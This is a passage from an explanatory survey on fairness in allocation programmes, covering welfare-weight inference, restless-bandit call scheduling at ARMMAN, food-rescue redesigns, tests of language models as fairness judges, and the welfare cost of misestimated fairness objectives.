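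This assumption fails if the excluded details are signs of need. Suppose officials give priority to households with elderly men because they consider them vulnerable, and these households also happen to spend more of the grant on food. An analyst using the model would infer that the officials value food consumption. No statistical test can fully rule this out, because nobody has measured the vulnerability the officials had in mind. An analyst who doubts the assumption can fix some of the values, for example by assuming equal welfare weights, and estimate the rest.

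Noise in the estimated benefits is a separate problem. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more flexible statistical method and with a correction for measurement error, and got similar results. This makes noise a less likely explanation for the main findings, but does not address the other two problems. A programme without a randomised trial would start from less reliable estimates.

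### Calls to mothers in India

In PROGRESA, each household had one estimated benefit, but in many programmes the benefit of helping someone changes from week to week, whether or not anyone helps them. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and ARMMAN's staff have time to phone only a small share of them to encourage them to continue.

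Researchers model this as a restless bandit, in which each woman is a Markov decision process with two states, listening or not, and two actions, calling her or not. "Restless" means that her state can change even without a call. The planner chooses at most $k$ women to call each week and tries to maximise the total number of weeks in which women listen. Computing an exact solution is infeasible for large programmes, because even 20 women have more than a million combinations of states.

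The usual shortcut is the Whittle index, which scores each woman separately. A woman's score is the hypothetical reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good for the planner, so it is higher when a call would achieve more. Staff then call the $k$ women with the highest scores.

The following example compares two women who are not currently listening. The last column is the total effect of one call over all later weeks, assuming no further calls.

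| | Starts listening without a call | Starts listening after a call | Keeps listening from one week to the next | Extra weeks of listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 10% | 40% | 30% | 0.38 |
| Woman 2 | 10% | 30% | 80% | **0.67** |

A call has a larger immediate effect on woman 1, but woman 2 is more likely to keep listening, so calling woman 2 achieves more in the long run. The Whittle index also accounts for the option to call again later.

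Mate, Madaan and colleagues tested this approach with ARMMAN in a seven-week study of 23,003 women, reported in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022). One group received calls chosen by the index, another received calls in a fixed rotation, and a third received no extra calls. Choosing calls by the index reduced drops in listening by about 30 per cent. The comparison groups make this stronger evidence than the food-rescue simulation, although it concerns listening to messages, not the health of mothers or babies.

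The standard objective counts a week of listening equally for every woman, so it is utilitarian. Maximising it can mean repeatedly passing over women who respond little to calls, even if they are the most disadvantaged. Staff who want to give a group priority can multiply its reward by a weight. In the example, woman 1 gets the call once her group's weight is about 1.8 times that of woman 2's group. This is the same kind of welfare weight that Björkegren and colleagues infer from past decisions, except that staff choose it in advance. Researchers have also used language models to write such reward functions from staff's instructions.

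Even when the weights are set openly, the estimates of benefit can be wrong. The field study estimated women's responses from the past behaviour of similar participants. If the estimates for one group are too low, its members get fewer calls, even if staff give that group a high weight.

### Offering food to several agencies at once

Some organisations receive little because of how a programme offers donations. In *People Over Algorithms*, written for the food-rescue software non-profit Food Rescue Hero, Ridge argues against letting recipients claim donations from an online list, because this favours organisations with staff to watch the list. Researchers found a similar problem at Feeding America, the food bank network that auctions some of its donations. *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most* (Levitt, 2026) describes how they redesigned the network's system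 for unexpected donations.

Under the old system, a food bank emailed each donation offer to local agencies, such as pantries and churches, one at a time. Each agency had 90 minutes to reply before the offer moved to the next, and after four refusals the system stopped offering the donation. Nearly a quarter of these donations were lost. Small agencies often missed out because they had nobody free to check for offers or collect the food. To avoid waste, the system made more offers to agencies that were likely to accept, which further disadvantaged the small ones.

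The redesign makes offers to several agencies at once and gives them 45 minutes to reply. If more than one accepts, a ranking decides who gets the food. The algorithm also accounts for each agency's need, which it treats as fixed and bases on the area the agency serves.

This can help small agencies without increasing waste. Suppose, for example, that a large agency accepts 60 per cent of offers and a small one accepts 20 per cent.

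| How the offers work | Large agency gets it | Small agency gets it | Nobody gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large agency first, then small | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Both at once, small agency has priority | 48% | **20%** | 32% |

Offering the food to the small agency first and then the large one would give the same result as the second row, but the large agency might wait 90 minutes. Offering it to both at once removes that delay. Reaching more agencies can also reduce waste, though a shorter deadline reduces this benefit if small agencies need longer to reply.

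The researchers tested the redesign in a simulator that represented different conditions and parts of the country. In these tests, lost donations fell substantially and the allocation became more equitable. Feeding America then adopted some of the recommendations, including the shorter deadline. Levitt's opening summary presents less waste and more food for smaller food banks as effects of the updated system, but the article reports only simulator results. Since Feeding America adopted only part of the design, the real effects could be smaller or different.

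The same article reports stronger evidence from VolunteerMatch, a website that lists volunteering opportunities. Everyone in a postcode used to see the same list in the same order, so the opportunities at the top attracted most of the applicants. A new algorithm moves an opportunity down the list once people have shown interest in it. In field experiments in Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California, the number of opportunities with at least one response rose by 8 per cent, with no significant fall in total matches. VolunteerMatch has made the algorithm its default. The experiments counted responses rather than volunteers who turned up.

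Even real improvements are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Ridge reports that after Food Rescue Hero began suggesting recipients, based partly on how long they had waited, deliveries doubled at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. Some of these sites may have been in the bottom quarter because of an unusually quiet period, so their deliveries would probably have risen anyway. The service may also have grown during that time. Withholding the suggestions in randomly chosen cities would separate these effects from the software's.

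### Who takes part

A programme that asks stakeholders what is fair also has to choose which stakeholders to ask. For *WeBuildAI*, 412 Food Rescue emailed its own contacts, and the researchers chose participants from those who replied. They looked for a range of experience, but all but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a background survey had at least a bachelor's degree. People who had stopped working with the organisation because they considered it unfair were unlikely to be among those contacts or to reply.

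The clients who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know how a donation reached their pantry and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations represented the clients' interests. But pantry staff also have interests of their own, such as regular deliveries and manageable quantities. In the earlier interviews, all five clients favoured allocation by need, while several recipient organisations were unwilling to rank needs.

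Adding clients could change the rule both through their models' votes on each donation and through their opinions on how many votes each group should get. The existing participants gave the staff almost half of the votes because staff know the most about the operation, but clients might put more weight on who goes without food when the operation makes a mistake.

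## Tests of language models as judges of fairness

Consulting stakeholders takes time, and some are hard to reach. Language models can read a case described in plain language and answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers have tested whether they could do part of this work. The tests cover three roles: an allocator decides who gets what, a stand-in answers survey questions in place of a person, and a translator turns a request such as "prioritise older women" into a reward function that an ordinary planning algorithm can maximise. These roles require different abilities, so success in one is little evidence about the others.

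### Dividing goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 as allocators: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used ten division problems that Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in a questionnaire, and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. One problem has three goods, 5 units of money and three people with these values:

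| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets good 1, person 2 gets good 2 and the money, and person 3 gets good 3, everyone has a payoff of 45. But person 3 envies person 1, because good 1 is worth 50 to person 3. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes the envy but makes the payoffs 45, 40 and 50. Of the people who answered, 55 per cent proposed the equal division and 13 per cent the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division 8 times in 100, Gemini twice, and Claude and Llama never. In another problem, without money, 33 per cent of people chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once and the other models never did.

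The results changed when the models only had to pick from a list of four or five divisions, most of them popular with people. GPT-4o then chose the equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem tested, and Claude more than 70 per cent in all but one. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2 per cent of the time, and Gemini most often picked the division with the highest total.

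The most likely explanation for GPT-4o's and Claude's results is that they had trouble finding equal divisions. In their written explanations, they hand out goods one at a time to whoever values them highly, which rarely produces equal payoffs, and they often make errors such as comparing values incorrectly. When told to care about inequality, GPT-4o still produced an equal division only about 17 per cent of the time, and the other models hardly ever did. A short program can list all 27 ways to give three goods to three people, so a planner does not need a language model for this step.

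Even when the models chose from a list, their answers depended on irrelevant details, such as the order in which the prompt listed the goods. When the prompt made the model one of the recipients, its answers changed, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it. People's answers to the same pair of problems did not change significantly.

### Allocating over many rounds

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a sequential problem. In each of 63 cases, the model hands out 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of differing ability. Each question represents a work opportunity, so a recipient that gets more questions counts as better off. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini index of the number of questions each recipient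 has received, and the overall score is fairness times efficiency.

The researchers also tested simple rules. The table compares some of these with the best and worst models and with Grok 4.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | **0.96** | 38.9 | **36.5** |
| Rule: the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | **122.2** | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
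| Rule: random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 High (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Sharing the tasks equally among $k$ of the 12 recipients gives a fairness of $k/12$. GPT-5's figure is therefore the same as for an equal split among five recipients, and DeepSeek's is close to that for seven. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency. The efficiency figures don't fit this well, because no model reached 60 per cent of the efficiency of the rule designed to maximise it. Grok 4 was less fair than random choice and barely more efficient. Poor allocation explains these results at least as well as a preference for efficiency. One cause may be a lack of memory, since the researchers kept only the three most recent rounds in the model's input, while the top-ranked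 rule uses a full count. Another may be that models with high ratings as chatbots tended to rely more on the initial ability ratings than on the recipients' actual results.

The balance between fairness and efficiency was easy to shift. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning per decision, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Warning ten of the models about penalties for inequality raised their fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6 points. Appeals to fairness as a norm or a value had less than half that effect on fairness. A model can also infer from a warning about penalties what the operator wants, so responding to it isn't necessarily a fault. But these figures depend on the instructions as well as the model, and rewording the instructions may change who gets the work.

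### Answering in place of people

Han and colleagues made the closest comparison between models and people. They took a study in which 150 people each judged ten divisions of treasure among four pirates, and gave every model the same questions in the same order, along with its own earlier answers. This produced 1,500 matched pairs of answers to 372 different questions. Some questions asked whether the participant's share was acceptable. Others offered a swap, and the researchers counted refusing the swap as accepting the share.

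The table shows how often each model gave the same answer as the person it was matched with, and how often people and models accepted divisions that met each fairness criterion defined in the first section. The divisions in the last three columns met only the weaker criteria, so the participant either had less than a quarter of the total value or envied somebody.

| | Agreement | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | PROP1 | EF1 |
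|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| Phi-4-14B | **67%** | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 94% | 55% | 7% | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 100% | 47% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 96% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 74% | 41% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

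Larger and more capable models did no better. Phi-4, the smallest of the seven, agreed with people most often. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, accepted every envy-free division and almost none that met only a weaker criterion. The other five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's o4-mini, varied in strictness, and the two smallest of those five barely distinguished between the strongest and weakest criteria.

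Agreement is a crude measure because people disagree with one another. If three of the four people who saw a question accepted the division, no single answer can match more than 75 per cent of them. A model can also score higher on agreement while being further from people's overall acceptance rate. People accepted 46 per cent of the maximin-share divisions, so a model that rejects all of them agrees with people 54 per cent of the time, while a model that accepts 46 per cent at random matches the overall rate but agrees only about 50 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-70B came within eight percentage points of people's acceptance rate on all five criteria, yet Phi-4 had the higher agreement. Acceptance rates are more useful to a planner who wants to know how many people would accept a division, and agreement is more useful for predicting a particular person's answer.

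Models also traded differently from people. In one version of the experiment, participants knew what each bundle was worth to everyone. When a swap would benefit both sides, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it at least 80 per cent of the time. When the only gain would go to the other pirate, people still swapped 17 per cent of the time. Six of the seven models never did, and Gemma did 2 per cent of the time.

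The wording of the question affected models and people differently. People accepted 73 per cent of divisions when asked whether their share was acceptable, but turned down only 31 per cent of swaps. The difference was small for GPT-5.6-Terra (30 and 26 per cent) and reversed for DeepSeek-R1 (25 and 46 per cent). A researcher who piloted a survey on either model would be misled about how much the wording matters to people. In their written reasoning, three models mostly calculated a fair share or envy when asked about acceptability. When offered a swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the division was envy-free.

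Two possible remedies had mixed results. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a generous person raised its acceptance of maximin-share bundles from 0 to 35 per cent when it could see only its own bundle, but lowered its acceptance of bundles worth more than half of the treasure from 100 to 37 per cent. Han and colleagues also trained Phi-4 and Gemma on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on new divisions. Phi-4 agreed with people more often on the acceptability questions, but only because it now answered yes to all of them, and yes was the most common human answer. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of human data, so training on more answers might give better results.

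The participants in this comparison lived mostly in the United States and Canada. They judged their own shares, so their answers mix fairness with self-interest, and the divisions involved no differences in need or merit. The comparison does not test how well these models would predict an impartial person's judgment about a hospital or a food bank.

### Turning requests into reward functions

A language model used as a translator works from a stated preference, so it doesn't have to infer what people want. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system for ARMMAN, the Indian health-message programme described in the previous section. Staff who want to give certain groups of mothers priority for phone calls would normally need a specialist to change the reward function.

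A person types a request, and Google's Gemini Pro writes two candidate reward functions as code. A learning algorithm trains a calling policy on each one in a simulator. Gemini then receives data on how the weeks of listening are distributed across age, income and other groups, picks the candidate that best fits the request, and uses it as the starting point for another round.

The researchers tested 16 requests in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. For each request, they wrote their own reward function, hid it from the model and used it to score the resulting policies. On a scale where random calls score 0 and a policy trained on the hidden function scores 1, the full system averaged 0.93. It averaged 0.87 without simulator feedback, and ARMMAN's usual utilitarian objective averaged 0.57.

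A request usually doesn't specify how much priority a group should get. For a request to favour older women, the researchers' function valued a week of listening at 2.1 for the oldest women and 0.1 for everyone else. In a published example, Gemini first wrote 1 and 0.6, then changed these to 1.2 and 1 after seeing the simulated results. Both functions favour older women, but only the researchers' function gives everyone else almost no priority. Vague wording also caused errors. The researchers used "technically challenged" to mean women who relied on a husband's or family phone, but Gemini's functions also used features such as illiteracy or a preference for evening calls. Behari and colleagues did not use the system in the real programme, and they advise health experts to monitor which groups benefit and correct misunderstandings.

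### Choosing between competing requests

A request can also contain conflicting goals. If staff ask to prioritise both older women and women on low incomes, a reward function may help one group at the other's expense. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the earlier system sometimes strongly favoured one of the two groups, and sometimes chose a function when another candidate was better for both.

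Their Social Choice Language Model takes this choice away from the language model. Gemini Pro still writes the 20 candidates, but a separate component scores how well each one serves each goal, and the user picks a welfare function to combine the scores. The researchers tested the utilitarian sum, Nash welfare and the minimum. These functions can each rank a different candidate first, as they did with policies A, B and C. Staff can see the scores and the welfare function, so they can check why a candidate won.

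The scores come either from simulations or from a language model that rates each candidate from 1 to 5. Both kinds of score can be wrong, but if every score is between $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ times its true value, the chosen candidate's welfare is at most a fraction $1-\alpha^2$ below the best available, which is 19 per cent for $\alpha = 0.9$. The proof works for any power mean but requires positive scores. The simulation scores measure the percentage change from the usual policy, so they can be negative when a candidate harms a group.

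In tests with 2,100 simulated mothers and 210 calls a week, the version with simulated scores beat the earlier system for all three welfare functions, on both the total gain of the two priority groups and the smaller of their gains. The version with scores from a language model did less well, but still beat the earlier system. ARMMAN's data contained few calls, so the researchers generated the effects of calls artificially.

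The "voters" in this system are goals, so the system does not consider groups that no goal mentions. For example, giving priority to poorer women can unintentionally reduce the benefits to better-educated women. Users can add a goal that penalises such side effects, and the table shows the results of doing so. The gain is the combined percentage change for the priority groups, and the side effects measure how far the distribution of benefits moved on features the request did not mention.

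| System | Gain for priority groups | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8 | 0.30 |
| The same, asked to avoid side effects | −0.3 | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1 | 0.32 |
| The same, with side effects as a scored goal | **15.4** | **0.10** |

Adding the goal to the request eliminated the first system's gain and barely reduced the side effects, while scoring the goal separately reduced them by about two-thirds. The rise from 13.1 to 15.4 is harder to explain, because with the same candidates and perfect scores, adding a goal could not improve a system's results on its original goals. The longer request may have produced better candidates, or the scores may have been inaccurate.

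Later work addresses some weaknesses of these two systems, which date from 2024. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) object that a newly written reward function doesn't guarantee performance on the programme's original goal. Their system keeps the original reward and lets the language model add only a bonus for the groups a request mentions. After each round, it compares the results and adjusts the bonus. In one illustration, a round raises the priority group's share of calls from 22 to 27.5 per cent and lowers the programme's usual measure from 82.4 to 80.7. Staff need not specify a weight between the two goals, which Xiong and Tambe present as an advantage. But the size of the bonus acts as that weight, so the language model chooses it unless staff look at such figures and decide when to stop.

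Cost and privacy are practical obstacles, since non-profits often can't send sensitive data to a large commercial model. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, instead train a smaller open model on comparisons between pairs of reward functions. These comparisons are unreliable because the quality of a reward function depends on the policy it produces, which is hard to foresee from the code. If $q$ is the estimated probability that the first function is better, their method trains on the least favourable probability within

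$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)} ,$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. With $\rho = 0.04$, an even comparison could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, while one at 0.95 could range only from about 0.91 to 0.99. The trained model therefore learns less from close comparisons. In simulations of ARMMAN's programme, it did about as well as the Decision-Language Model and cost much less to run. However, a language model also made the comparisons, so the method doesn't add any new information about what staff or mothers want. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same task to test a robust training method. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) still lists trade-offs between several goals, and people who give misleading feedback on purpose, among the problems that need more research.

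### Could models reduce the number of questions?

The case for using language models as stand-ins is that people have limited time and patience for comparisons. If a language model's mistakes were random, collecting more comparisons from it could make up for them. GPT-5.6-Terra disagreed with people 39 per cent of the time. Under the simpler noise model described earlier, answers with that error rate would require about 21 times as many comparisons as error-free ones, but a language model could supply those in minutes.

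The measured errors are systematic, however. GPT-5.6-Terra accepts 1 per cent of the maximin-share divisions, whereas people accept 46 per cent. Asking the model about a thousand more such divisions would only make a planner more confident in the wrong figure. In practice, an agent that insists on an envy-free division when negotiating for someone may turn down a deal that the person would have taken.

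Models agreed with people most when a share was very small or very large, and people also agreed with one another in those cases. A planner could skip asking people about them, but the models are least reliable on close cases, where a person's answer reveals more about their fairness preference.

Translators are a better way to save people's time, because a single sentence can replace many comparisons and staff can check the simulated results before anyone is affected. They could also show staff several candidates with different degrees of priority, so that the meaning of "prioritise" isn't left to the model. But a translator still captures only the wishes of whoever types the request. At ARMMAN that would be a member of staff, so the mothers would have to be asked separately.

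A planner who still wants to use a model in place of people could ask people a random sample of the questions and use their answers to correct the model's. How many human answers this saves depends on whether the model's answers vary with people's. GPT-5.6-Terra rejects nearly every maximin-share division, so the planner would have to learn which ones people would accept almost entirely from the human sample.

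## What a wrong fairness objective costs

A planner who estimates a fairness preference, whether from people's answers or a language model's, will usually get some of it wrong. The estimate may overstate or understate inequality aversion, or give some people the wrong weight. The system may also check fairness at the wrong times, or enforce a constraint that backfires.

Researchers measure such errors by assuming they know the true objective and calculating how much worse the chosen policy scores on it than the best available policy. The result is a calculated loss of welfare rather than observed harm.

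### Too much or too little inequality aversion

The next table does this for policies A, B and C from the first section, whose returns are (9, 1), (5, 4) and (4.4, 4.4). Each row is an objective a system might optimise, and each of the last three columns is one stakeholders might actually hold. The percentages compare each score with the best available.

| Objective optimised | Policy chosen | Score if the average matters | Score if Nash welfare matters | Score if the worst-off person matters |
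|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | 5 (100%) | 3 (67%) | 1 (23%) |
| Nash welfare | B | 4.5 (90%) | 4.47 (100%) | 4 (91%) |
| Worst-off person | C | 4.4 (88%) | 4.4 (98%) | 4.4 (100%) |

If the goal is to help the worst-off person, deploying A gives that person 1 out of a possible 4.4, a loss of 77 per cent. The opposite mistake loses only 12 per cent. This difference depends on the available policies, so it isn't a general argument for erring towards equality. If the only options were (1, 1) and (0.9, 100), a planner who maximised the minimum would choose (1, 1) and give up 98 per cent of the possible average.

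One person's outcome can also change a lot even when the loss of welfare is small. Suppose stakeholders rank outcomes by a power mean with $p = 0.7$, which makes B the best policy, but the planner estimates $p = 0.8$ and deploys A. By the stakeholders' measure, A is less than 2 per cent worse than B, yet person 2 gets 1 instead of 4. Two policies always score about the same near the value of $p$ at which the preferred one switches, however differently they treat individuals.

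### How the loss depends on the error in p

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, prove a limit on this kind of loss. Suppose the planner uses the best policy for an exponent $p$, but the true exponent is a higher number $q$. If every reward lies between $L$ and $U$, and a run has $H$ steps, the loss is at most

$$(q-p)\,U H\,\kappa \ln \kappa, \qquad \text{where } \kappa = U/L .$$

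The proof uses the fact that the power mean of any fixed list of returns rises with the exponent, and that the spread of the returns limits how fast it rises. Similar reasoning covers the case where the true exponent is below the planner's.

The limit is very loose. For policies A, B and C, treated as a single step with $L = 1$ and $U = 9$, it is about 178 times the error in $p$. No policy has an average above 5, so the limit is uninformative unless the error is below about 0.03. Optimising Nash welfare when the average matters is an error of 1 in $p$, yet the table shows that it lowers the average by only 0.5. Kim and colleagues use the result mainly to justify starting training for one exponent from a policy already trained for a nearby one.

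### Portfolios of policies

Their main proposal is to compute a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a good option for every exponent $p$ from minus infinity to 1, so that no one has to commit to a single exponent. A policy is good for a given $p$ if it reaches at least a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the best achievable welfare for that $p$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to alpha-fairness.) The method works for both expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns.

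The algorithm starts at $p_0 = -\ln n / \ln(1/\alpha)$, where $n is the number of stakeholders. This exponent is low enough that its best policy is also good enough for every lower exponent, including the minimum. The algorithm then uses binary search to find a higher exponent up to which it can guarantee that the policy remains good enough. It adds the best policy for that new exponent to the portfolio and repeats the search from there until the exponent reaches 1.

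With policies A, B and C and $\alpha = 0.9$, the search starts at an exponent of about −6.6, where C is best. C is good enough up to about 0.88, where A is best, and A is good enough from there to 1, so the portfolio is C and A. It leaves out B, which is best over a wide range of exponents, because C stays within about 2 per cent of B there. For every exponent, the better of A and C reaches at least 98 per cent of the best achievable welfare. B alone would have met the 90 per cent target, so the algorithm doesn't always find the smallest portfolio.

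The size of the portfolio depends on the spread of rewards. Between one policy and the next, the best achievable welfare rises by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, except possibly at the last step. Each person's total reward lies between $HL$ and $HU$, so the best achievable welfare can't rise by more than a factor of $\kappa$ over the whole range of exponents. The number of policies is therefore at most about

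$$1 + \frac{2 \ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the limit is about 45 policies if the highest reward is 10 times the lowest, and about 88 if it is 100 times the lowest. If rewards hardly differ, each policy gets nearly the same score under every power mean, so one policy is enough. The number of stakeholders does not affect the limit.

### How well small portfolios did

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods in a made-up disaster. The second is a health task, choosing which mothers should receive phone calls in ARMMAN's programme, described earlier. It has a separate reward function for each social group given priority. In the third, a simulated taxi serves four routes, some easier than others.

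The table shows the share of achievable welfare that each portfolio reached at the exponent where it did worst. The last column gives the average result of ten attempts with the same number of randomly chosen exponents.

| Task | Number of policies | Portfolio algorithm | Random exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 1 | 70.6% | 64.7% |
| Disaster | 2 | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Disaster | 4 | **99.8%** | 88.8% |
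| Health | 1 | 92.4% | 71.6% |
| Health | 2 | 98.2% | 94.1% |
| Health | 4 | **98.2%** | 94.7% |
| Taxi | 1 | 66% | 66% |
| Taxi | 2 | 61% | 61% |
| Taxi | 3 | 97% | 65% |
| Taxi | 8 | 87% | 67% |
| Taxi | 10 | **99%** | 65% |

A planner who optimised one randomly chosen exponent would achieve only about 65 per cent of the possible welfare in the disaster task and 72 per cent in the health task. In both tasks, adding a second policy produced most of the improvement, even when its exponent was random. Adding more policies with random exponents helped little, whereas the algorithm could pick exponents for which the existing policies performed poorly.

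In the taxi task, performance fell when the portfolio grew from one policy to two, and again when it grew from three to eight. This can happen because the algorithm computes each portfolio afresh for a different $\alpha$, so a larger portfolio may not contain the policies of a smaller one. The portfolio of eight also missed its 90 per cent target, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies. Their guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this task, because the proof requires positive rewards, while the taxi earns nothing for moving and loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place.

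In all three tasks, the researchers chose from a fixed set of already trained policies. A score of 100 per cent means matching the best policy in that set, and a better one may exist outside it. The search can also take a lot of computation. Finding the four disaster policies required solving 43 optimisation problems, while a simpler method that solved only four reached 92.1 per cent.

Someone must still choose from the portfolio. A planner who has C and A, and picks A when the worst-off person is what matters, gets 1 out of 4.4 as before. But no one has to name an exponent to make the choice. For the health task, Kim and colleagues plot how three policies affect mothers of different ages and education levels, so staff can compare the results directly.

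### Wrong weights

A portfolio covers uncertainty about $p$ but not about how much each stakeholder should count. In the disaster task, one neighbourhood cluster has 36 residents and another has 2,782, but both have the same weight. Someone who thinks each resident, rather than each cluster, should count equally can't rely on the guarantee for any $p$.

Suppose person 2 stands for a group three times as large as person 1's. The weighted averages are then 3 for policy A, 4.25 for B and 4.4 for C. A planner who mistakenly ignores group size and maximises the plain average picks A, whose weighted average is 68 per cent of C's.

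Small errors in weights are less serious if the true objective is a weighted sum. If each weight is within 10 per cent of the correct one and no utility is negative, the chosen policy achieves at least $0.9/1.1$, or about 82 per cent, of the best possible score. This guarantee does not apply when the weighted sum is a substitute for a nonlinear welfare function.

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people receive (1, 4) from one action and (3, 1) from another. Taking the first action 58 per cent of the time maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns, and gives the two people about 1.83 and 2.75. The matching weights for a weighted sum of the returns are one divided by each person's expected return, or 0.545 and 0.364. With these weights, both actions score 2, so every mixture of them has the same weighted sum. If the first weight is 1 per cent too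 high, always taking the second action maximises the weighted sum, but loses 23 per cent of the Nash welfare. If it is 1 per cent too low, always taking the first action maximises the sum, and loses 11 per cent.

The FairDICE algorithm learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and finds such weights itself. It penalises departures from the recorded behaviour, which leaves only one best policy for each set of weights, so a small error in the weights changes the policy only slightly. To test how much the weights matter, the researchers multiplied each one by a random factor. Nash welfare was highest with the original weights and fell as the weights moved away from them.

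They also compared FairDICE's weights with equal weights, which maximise the total, in a grid with three goals. The equal-weights policy earned a total of 0.086, against 0.082 for the policy trained on Nash welfare. But it scored 0.500 on Jain's index of equality, against 0.996 for the Nash policy, and its Nash welfare, as a geometric mean, was about 11 per cent as high. Even the random movement recorded in the data had higher Nash welfare than the equal-weights policy. As with A, B and C, maximising the total when Nash welfare mattered did much more harm than maximising Nash welfare when the total mattered.

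### When the right amount of inequality aversion changes

An initially correct estimate of $p$ can become wrong later. Echenique and colleagues use welfare functions that become more utilitarian as conditions worsen, and they apply them to a ventilator shortage. In their numerical example, vulnerable patients have a 10 per cent chance of survival without a ventilator and stronger patients have a 50 per cent chance. A ventilator doubles each group's chance. The table shows the results when there are enough ventilators for half of the patients.

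| Share of patients who are vulnerable | Who has priority | Average survival | Lowest chance of survival | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stronger patients | 71% | 10% | 0.441 |
| 10% | Vulnerable patients | 67% | 20% | **0.456** |
| 30% | Stronger patients | 63% | 10% | **0.412** |
| 30% | Vulnerable patients | 51% | 20% | 0.389 |

Giving vulnerable patients priority stops being the better policy once they make up about 19 per cent of the total. A hospital that still did so at 30 per cent would save 51 of every 100 patients instead of 63. Measured by the welfare function, the loss is only about 5 per cent, so a small percentage again corresponds to a large difference in outcomes. Someone who always puts the worst-off first would not consider the lower number saved a loss.

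A simple emergency rule can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for two patients, one vulnerable and one stronger. Its rule is to maximise average survival in an emergency, defined as welfare below 0.4, and otherwise to maximise the lowest chance of survival. Maximising the average gives the ventilator to the stronger patient and produces a welfare of 0.55, which is not an emergency. Maximising the lowest chance gives it to the vulnerable patient and produces a welfare of 0.2, which is. Whichever patient gets the ventilator, the resulting welfare means the rule would have given it to the other. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the welfare level that sets the degree of inequality aversion to equal the level that results from applying it.

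Some official guidance supports their view. New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines aim to save the most lives in an influenza pandemic, and recommendations for Italian intensive care during Covid-19 followed a similar principle. But Echenique and colleagues note that governments have also responded to crises by moving education spending towards vulnerable students. Early in a pandemic, planners might likewise vaccinate the people at greatest risk first and consider efficiency later. A planner who has measured inequality aversion in normal times can't assume that it will fall in a crisis.

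### Checking fairness at the wrong times

A plan can look fair at the end of a run and unfair along the way, as the vaccine example in the theory section showed. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) found this in a lending simulation that started from real credit-score data. The policy aimed for long-term equality between two groups. Their chances of getting and repaying a loan eventually became similar, but differed greatly during the first 20 steps. People who need a loan during those steps don't benefit from later equality, and according to the study, early unfairness could also damage public trust.

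Checking fairness at every step can also miss unfairness over the whole period. Suppose a lender accepts half of qualified applicants in the first year and 90 per cent in the second, with the same rates for both groups. Each group has 100 qualified people. If 80 people in group 1 but only 20 in group 2 apply in the first year, and the rest apply in the second, the lender accepts 58 per cent of group 1 and 82 per cent of group 2 over the two years.

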